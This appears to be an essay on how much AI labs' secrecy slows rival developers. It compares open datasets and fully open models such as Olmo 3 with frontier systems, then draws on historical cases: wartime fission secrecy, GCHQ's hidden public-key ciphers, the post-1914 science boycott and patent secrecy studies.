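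The finished dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The team also trained a classifier to rate how educational each page is and used it to select a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on this subset did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same approach into a contest. It fixed the training code and a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and entrants changed only how they selected the data, for models from 412 million to 7 billion parameters. Using a small classifier to pick good pages worked best. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion of the selected tokens scored 64 per cent on MMLU, against 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the compute.

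Later projects have built on this work. *GneissWeb* (2025) used FineWeb as its baseline, and models trained on GneissWeb outperformed those trained on FineWeb throughout training. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that adding model-based filters to simple rules roughly doubled the amount of good data without lowering scores. Followers no longer need a frontier lab's data paper to build a decent web dataset.

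### Filters that stop helping at scale

The best choice of data filter depends on how much compute a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several public filtering methods with the unfiltered pool. With a large enough model and enough training steps, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results than training on any filtered dataset. Filtering still helped on smaller compute budgets.

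A shortage of filtered text probably explains part of this. The filter behind DataComp-LM's main dataset kept only 2.1 per cent of the pool, so a long training run has to repeat the remaining text many times. A 15-trillion-token run would go through FineWeb-Edu more than 11 times. Larger models may also learn from low-quality pages that smaller ones can't use.

Open labs' trials are tiny compared with frontier runs. By the usual rule, one of FineWeb's filter tests took

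*6 × 1.71 × 10⁹ × 2.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations,*

about one 130,000th of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Many standard tests are no use at this size either. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that many tasks were too hard for its small models to reveal which dataset was better.

Ettinger and colleagues partly worked around this. For their smallest trials, they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer rather than whether it answered correctly. A small model can improve on that measure long before it starts answering correctly. This makes small trials more precise, but a result from a model with 1 billion parameters may still not apply to one with 400 billion.

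A frontier lab's paper could have reported which filters still helped in a very large run. Open labs can test a filter on small models of several sizes and check whether the trend reverses, but they cannot rule out a reversal at sizes beyond their largest model.

### How far Olmo 3 got

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as DeepSeek-V3 and a thirty-sixth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The period from the start of training to the evaluation of the first Think model lasted about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes most of the research, because the team developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32B model.

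In December 2025 Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. The table compares it with IFM's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, also fully open, and with Qwen 3 32B.

| Test (%) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
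| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |

Olmo nearly matched Qwen 3 on mathematics after training on about a sixth as many tokens, but trailed it by 10 points on science questions. Ai2 ran all these tests itself, and Qwen 3 was seven months old when Olmo came out.

Ettinger and colleagues did not include closed models in their comparison. Olmo 3 matched the score that OpenAI's o1 had reached on competition mathematics a year earlier but was 18 points behind it on science, although the test set-ups may differ. By then there were better closed models than o1, including Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two days before Olmo 3. Epoch AI publishes lags for open-weight models but no separate figure for fully open ones. Olmo 3's scores suggest that fully open models lag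 by more than the three to four months Epoch found for open-weight models on general ability.

IFM's K2 Horizon came closer to the frontier in 2026. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. According to IFM's model card, it scored 70.2 per cent on a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 77.9 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 80.5 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On research-level physics problems it scored 8.6 per cent, compared with 20.9 for GLM-5.2 and 16.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. IFM did not compare it with the strongest closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

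Nathan Lambert, who led much of Ai2's post-training, left the institute in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* he describes the Olmo models as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. He also thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

Lambert's account of 2025 shows that a published method can be of little use to a lab that can't act on it quickly. Ai2 had used the kind of reward behind R1 before DeepSeek released that model, so it did not need OpenAI to explain this part of the method. But Lambert writes that the institute was "too slow to react to reasoning models". It had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 and finished in November, ten months after R1.

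### Published failures and who used them

Open labs also publish what went wrong. Ettinger and colleagues released their training logs and described what happened over the 56 days. Crashes slowed pretraining. During post-training they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, because nobody has a good theory for choosing one. An unstable cluster made the preference stage take several days instead of less than one, and the reinforcement learning runs also lost at least a day. Followers can use such details to plan how many chips and days they will need.

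Stanford's Marin project posts its experiments on GitHub as it plans and runs them, so both its failures and its successes are public. In October 2025, Hugging Face published the *Smol Training Playbook*, a long guide to training SmolLM3 that covers bugs and dead ends as well as the final settings.

Other labs use this work. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes how Nvidia's researchers used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to pick out high-quality pages when they tested their own web dataset. There is no comparable evidence about the frontier labs, but they rarely disclose what they borrow, so they may also use open datasets and guides.

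GeekWire reported in May 2026 that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the Olmo group, had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Microsoft could already read the Olmo recipe for free. It may have wanted these people for new research, but the hires also suggest that a team knows things about building models that even complete documentation doesn't convey. If so, followers would still have had plenty to learn after reading a full GPT-4 paper.

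### What Chinese reports add

Chinese open-weight developers train much larger models than most fully open labs do, and the best of their reports cover large-scale training in detail. DeepSeek's V3 report, for example, includes a trial on models of 229 billion parameters, over seven times the size of Ai2's largest Olmo.

These reports contain much less detail about data. For V3, DeepSeek disclosed the amount of text and a shift towards mathematics and code, but not the sources, proportions or filters. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* notes that some Chinese developers offer limited insight into how they built their downloadable models. Their reports and the open labs' datasets therefore complement each other, as the table shows for the main details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4.

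| What OpenAI withheld | Best public substitute | What followers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | DeepSeek's and Meta's reports | Little that has stopped them matching GPT-4 |
| Pretraining data | FineWeb, DataComp-LM and Olmo's data | Filter tests at frontier scale, and licensed text |
| Post-training | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and R1 | Real users' prompts and large sets of human comparisons |
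| Failed trials | Logs from Meta, Ai2 and Marin, and R1's two failures | Failures that occur only in the largest runs |

The main weakness of the open substitutes is that they came late. FineWeb appeared 15 months after GPT-4, and DeepSeek's V3 report 21 months after it. Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, in October 2026, nearly two years after V3. A follower that waited for these substitutes would have started much later than if OpenAI had published GPT-4's recipe in March 2023. As of 2026, the substitutes cover most of what a follower would need to build a model like GPT-4, but much less of what it would need to match the current frontier.

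### The open labs' reply and their money

People who run open labs argue that they can help followers without matching the frontier. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites an internal estimate that, in some cases, 82 per cent of a training effort goes on exploration and the rest on the final model. When a lab publishes its exploration, others can skip the same experiments. If a follower with the same split skipped a quarter of its exploration and put the savings into its final run, that run would be about 2.1 times as large. Ai2 has an interest in a high figure, because it depends on grants for work that others can reuse.

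Lambert calls Ai2's best work "research infrastructure" because it lets outsiders ask specific questions about training that no single lab has time to answer. Ai2 lists examples from 2026, including studies of where a model's reasoning comes from and of gaps in its medical knowledge. These studies are valuable, but they help scientists understand models more than they help companies catch up. In an interview Ai2 published in May 2026, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, argued that its projects prove "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". The test scores don't support his claim if the frontier means the most capable language models.

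Open labs also have far less money. In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, or about $30 million a year. OpenAI spent that annual amount on research compute roughly every two days in 2024. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Ai2 had about 200 staff and full funding for its 2026 programmes, but that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving to work on large-scale AI. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi later joined Microsoft.

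Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, now funds the institute through grants for individual proposals instead of a yearly budget. People familiar with the change told GeekWire that they expected future money to favour practical applications over building open models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its strategy. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google's latest grant to Ai2 is also for an application, a climate model, and provides about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits.

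Investors are putting more money into open-weight companies. Reflection AI had raised over $2 billion before releasing any model, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, and Nvidia has also backed Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. These companies let customers download their models, but a business has less reason than a non-profit to share its data and failed trials.

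Ai2 began using a new Nvidia cluster in May 2026, paid for by the five-year award, and its researchers plan further work on large-scale pretraining. On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, a group of language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which it built for studying how models learn.

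## Earlier attempts to slow rivals by secrecy

Governments, scientists and firms withheld research to slow rivals long before language models existed. Historians now have records from both sides of some of these attempts, and economists have measured the losses in others.

### Fission research goes quiet

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a uranium atom can split when a neutron, a particle from the core of an atom, hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the question. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its neutron measurements that spring anyway, and the Americans then published theirs. By the end of the year, physicists had written nearly 100 papers on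 fission.

A second attempt worked because the war had changed minds. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors could submit papers to establish who had found something first, and the journals held them until after the war. In January 1941 the *Physical Review* received one reporting the discovery of plutonium, which it printed in 1946.

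Secrecy may have kept Germany's physicists from learning that graphite could work in a reactor. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that very pure graphite would do, and Szilard got him to keep the result secret. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded in 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans used heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. If Fermi had published, they could have learned that their test was wrong. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame, and army officials apparently thought purer graphite would cost too much. The German project was also tiny compared with the American one, so it would probably have failed even with the right measurement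 for graphite.

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went to a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to his 1940 discovery that uranium sometimes splits by itself. He found no responses, and he saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

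Flyorov's letter may have made little difference, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on how to make a bomb. The government restarted its uranium research that September. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of a history of the hydrogen bomb, project leader Igor Kurchatov mentioned about 3,000 pages of new intelligence in September 1944. A physicist who joined the secret police's atomic section after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes.

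In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Army published some of the Manhattan Project's secrets in a report by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The report explained the main ways of producing bomb material but left out the bomb's design. The Soviet Union soon printed its own translation, and in August 1949 it tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, four years after the first American test.

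Nobody can say how much time the Smyth Report saved Soviet scientists, because they also had a stolen description of the bomb design. Historians usually credit espionage, which yielded thousands of pages of secrets, with saving one or two years. Kurchatov reportedly thought that uranium seized in Germany had saved about a year. If both estimates are right, the uranium may have saved nearly as much time as the espionage.

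### Britain, a follower with inside knowledge

About two dozen scientists from Britain worked during the war at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The McMahon Act of August 1946 barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. William Penney, one of the scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, later led Britain's own bomb project.

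Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later. The American project had taken about three years from 1942. The British weapon designers knew a good deal about the bomb, but the Americans had kept the British out of the Hanford plutonium works even during the war, so British engineers had to design their reactors and chemical plant largely by themselves. The reactors at Windscale started up in 1950 and 1951, and the test had to wait for plutonium. Post-war Britain was also short of money, materials and engineers.

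The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did, although it had no official team at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, its most useful spy there, was a member of the British mission, and he also helped Penney's project until his arrest in 1950. The two followers therefore had some of the same inside knowledge. The Soviet project had started earlier, and Stalin gave it priority for the country's labour and materials. This suggests that resources mattered more than access to American secrets once a follower knew the basic design. But nobody can tell how much of its six years Britain spent working out what Hanford's engineers already knew.

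### Skill that documents do not carry

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons programmes and the recollections of weapon designers to argue that some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people, as *tacit knowledge*, or skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. They argue that if designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

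The first bomb designers badly underestimated this kind of work. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists hadn't expected.

An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and gave them access only to unclassified information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, and a design is only a small part of what a new nuclear state needs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*,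 lists bomb material, processing plants, specialists in several fields, computing power, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and he says the list is incomplete.

### Secret ciphers and their public rediscovery

Building bombs requires factories, so lack of knowledge is rarely the only thing holding a follower back. Cryptography is different because a mathematician can rediscover a cipher with pencil and paper.

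Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With a *public-key* method, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a second key that unscrambles it. The best-known version works as follows:

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *n*, along with another number, *e*.
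2. The receiver finds a number *d* such that *e × d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *(p − 1)(q − 1)*, and keeps *d* secret.
3. The sender turns a message, written as a number *m*, into *c*, the remainder when *mᵉ* is divided by *n*.
4. The receiver recovers *m* as the remainder when *cᵈ* is divided by *n*.

If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *n* is 33, and *e* can be 3 and *d* can be 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long, because anyone who can split *n* into its two primes can work out *d*.

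Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found this method and two related ideas before public researchers did, but the agency kept their work secret until 1997. The table also includes a cipher attack that IBM researchers discovered.

| Idea | Found in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
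| A working method based on two primes | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Two people can agree on a secret key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Nearly 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, an attack on many ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The people who rediscovered GCHQ's ideas had no product to examine and didn't know there was anything to find. Few people outside government studied ciphers in 1970, but computers were becoming cheaper and networks were spreading, so more people had a reason to start. After Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months to find a method. Cocks had also found his soon after a colleague told him about Ellis's idea. Knowing what to look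 for therefore saved years, while working out the details took months or less.

The IBM case shows that access to a finished design may not reveal the reasons behind it. The US government adopted IBM's DES cipher as a standard in 1977, and anyone could read the full design, including the tables of numbers it used to scramble data. IBM's researchers had chosen those tables to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis, but at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA) they kept both the attack and their reasons secret. Outsiders studied the tables for years, and some suspected a hidden weakness, but nobody published the attack until 1990. Followers who study an open-weight model are in a similar position, because they can inspect every number in it without learning why the developer's choices produced it.

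The US government also tried to control what academics published. In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret a cipher device he had invented, then withdrew the order within months after he protested publicly. In 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, though Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA had no power to stop a paper under this arrangement, and academic cryptography was already growing fast. Its main annual conference started the same year. It is therefore impossible to say whether the reviews slowed anyone.

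Cryptographers came to distrust secret designs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. They acknowledge that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but argue that its designers then miss flaws that outsiders would have found. A lab that hides its methods to keep a commercial lead has less reason to worry about missed flaws, but it still loses the corrections that readers of a paper would have sent.

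### Scientists without foreign journals

Historians can't know what would have happened in the 1940s if the withheld papers had been published. Economists have come closer to learning whether secrecy slows rivals by studying events that cut some researchers off from new knowledge but not others.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the First World War and the boycott that followed, when scientists from the Allied countries shut out those from Germany and its partners until 1926. Arrival stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to get there before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

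The share of citations that scientists gave to the other side's recent work soon fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists didn't know about the new papers, since hostility would probably have led them to stop citing the old ones too.

To measure the damage, Iaria and his co-authors followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Some fields had relied heavily on research from countries that became enemies. Of the leading papers that American biochemists cited before the war, 32 per cent came from the other side, mostly from Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. A simplified version of their equation is

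*papers published = β × (pre-war reliance on leading enemy research) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + scientist's usual output + effect of the year*

The equation controls for differences in how much each scientist usually published and for year-to-year changes that affected everyone. A negative β means that output fell more after 1914 among scientists who had relied more on enemy research. When the researchers counted only the most-cited 1 per cent of papers as leading research, β was −1.73, with a standard error of 0.64. By this estimate, American biochemists published 33 per cent fewer papers a year than they would have if they had depended on foreign work as little as biologists did. When leading research meant the top 3 per cent, β was −0.78, less than half as large, so losing access to the very best papers reduced output the most.

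The war could have caused the drop in other ways, for instance by drafting students or moving chemists into weapons work, but the result held up when Iaria and colleagues controlled for war deaths, left out chemistry and compared only fields on the same side. The war also ended conferences and personal contact, so the 33 per cent drop is not the effect of late journals alone. Output also fell somewhat among scientists who had relied on research from allied countries, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the main test.

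Output fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists with above-median productivity as among the rest. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 seem to contradict this, since he thought the strongest labs lost the least when OpenAI withheld its code. Part of the explanation is that a scientist who rarely publishes has few papers to lose. The studies also differ in what was lost, which was code in Cottier's case and new research in the other.

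### Secret patents and early patents

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of these orders in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this variation to study the effect of delay. He compared each secret patent with others from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of the secrecy.

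Among inventors who were not government research contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to attract any later citation. No effect appeared among contractors or when the two groups were combined. The estimate therefore depends on separating the groups, which is sensible because contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers. Patents began listing citations only in 1947, so the data also miss the earliest follow-up work.

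Gross traced the lost citations mainly to inventions that followed within three or four years. After that, inventors cited patents that had been secret for long and short periods about equally often. Secrecy delayed or prevented a generation of follow-up work, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

The orders also limited the spread of inventions, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents. Secrecy also hurt inventors. Firms that received many orders were less likely to file patents in the same fields after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

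A change in American law later provided a test in the opposite direction. Before November 2000 the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. From then on it published most applications after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, took 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 that each had a "twin" in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. They calculated

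*effect = (change in citations to American patents) − (change in citations to their European twins)*

Because the twins describe the same inventions, the subtraction removes the effects of changes in the economy or in the quality of the ideas. American patents gained 14.7 per cent more citations over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29 per cent sooner. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents filed just before and just after the change and also found that citations rose.

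These figures probably understate the effect of publication. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* explains that the European office was already publishing the same inventions after 18 months, so the study measures only what American publication added. Hegde and colleagues estimated the average speed-up at about two years in the 2022 version of the study and about a year and a half in the version published in 2023.

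If the effect grows in proportion to time, which is only a guess, a six-month embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind would reduce follow-up citations by 4 or 5 per cent. That is a small loss, but six months is a much larger share of a method's useful life in AI than in most industries.

The study also found that the most similar patents overlapped less after the change, which suggests that fewer inventors were unknowingly repeating each other's work. This supports the argument that secretive labs waste effort by solving the same problems separately.

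Publication didn't discourage research either. Firms in fields that had the longest delays before the change raised their research spending afterwards, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the US Senate that early publication would stifle invention. Disclosing 16 months earlier was associated with about 4 per cent more spending. These firms could expect a patent to protect what they disclosed, whereas OpenAI would have had much less protection if it had published how it built GPT-4.

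### What carries over to AI labs

| Case | Cost of repeating the work | Could the follower see a working product? | Did people carry knowledge out? | Who kept the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Very high | Yes, from 1945 | Yes, as spies | A state |
| British bomb | Very high | Yes | Yes, legally, before 1946 | A state |
| Public-key ciphers | Almost nothing | No | No | A state |
| Wartime patents | Varied | Rarely | Some contractors, with permission | A state |
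| Science after 1914 | Varied | Not applicable | Hardly at all | Both sides, through war and boycott |
| AI labs since 2022 | Low for many post-training methods, very high for pretraining | Usually | Often | Each firm separately |

The Soviet and British bombs resemble large pretraining runs, which require huge resources even from a follower that knows the method. Public-key ciphers are closer to DeepSeek's reasoning method, which took few resources to try once a lab had a good base model. But GCHQ's gaps of three to six years are far too long to be a guide for AI, because only a handful of academics were looking for new ciphers, while thousands of well-paid researchers were trying to match o1 within weeks of its release.

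A released model shows followers that something is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did and GCHQ's secret memos could not. But the history of DES suggests that the reasons behind a design can stay hidden for a long time. A follower would come closest to repeating Bothe's mistake if it tried a good method, got a poor result for an unrelated reason and gave up. DeepSeek could have given up on reinforcement learning this way after its first, small-scale trials. A paper reporting that the method worked would have helped most at that point.

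A wartime inventor who broke a secrecy order faced up to two years in prison, but AI researchers can join a rival and use their tacit knowledge there. The First World War figure therefore probably overstates the loss for a well-funded company in San Francisco, whose staff can still talk to people at rival labs. It may be a better guide for a university group without those contacts, although that group can still read everything other labs publish.

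In wartime, the US government could silence every inventor in the country who worked on radar, while an AI company has that power only over its own staff. In 1939, a single team that preferred to publish was enough to defeat Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret, and DeepSeek and Meta have similarly undermined secrecy by publishing since 2023. But company secrets have no set end date, whereas the patent office's secrecy orders ended almost all at once in 1945, and inventors could then read what they had missed.
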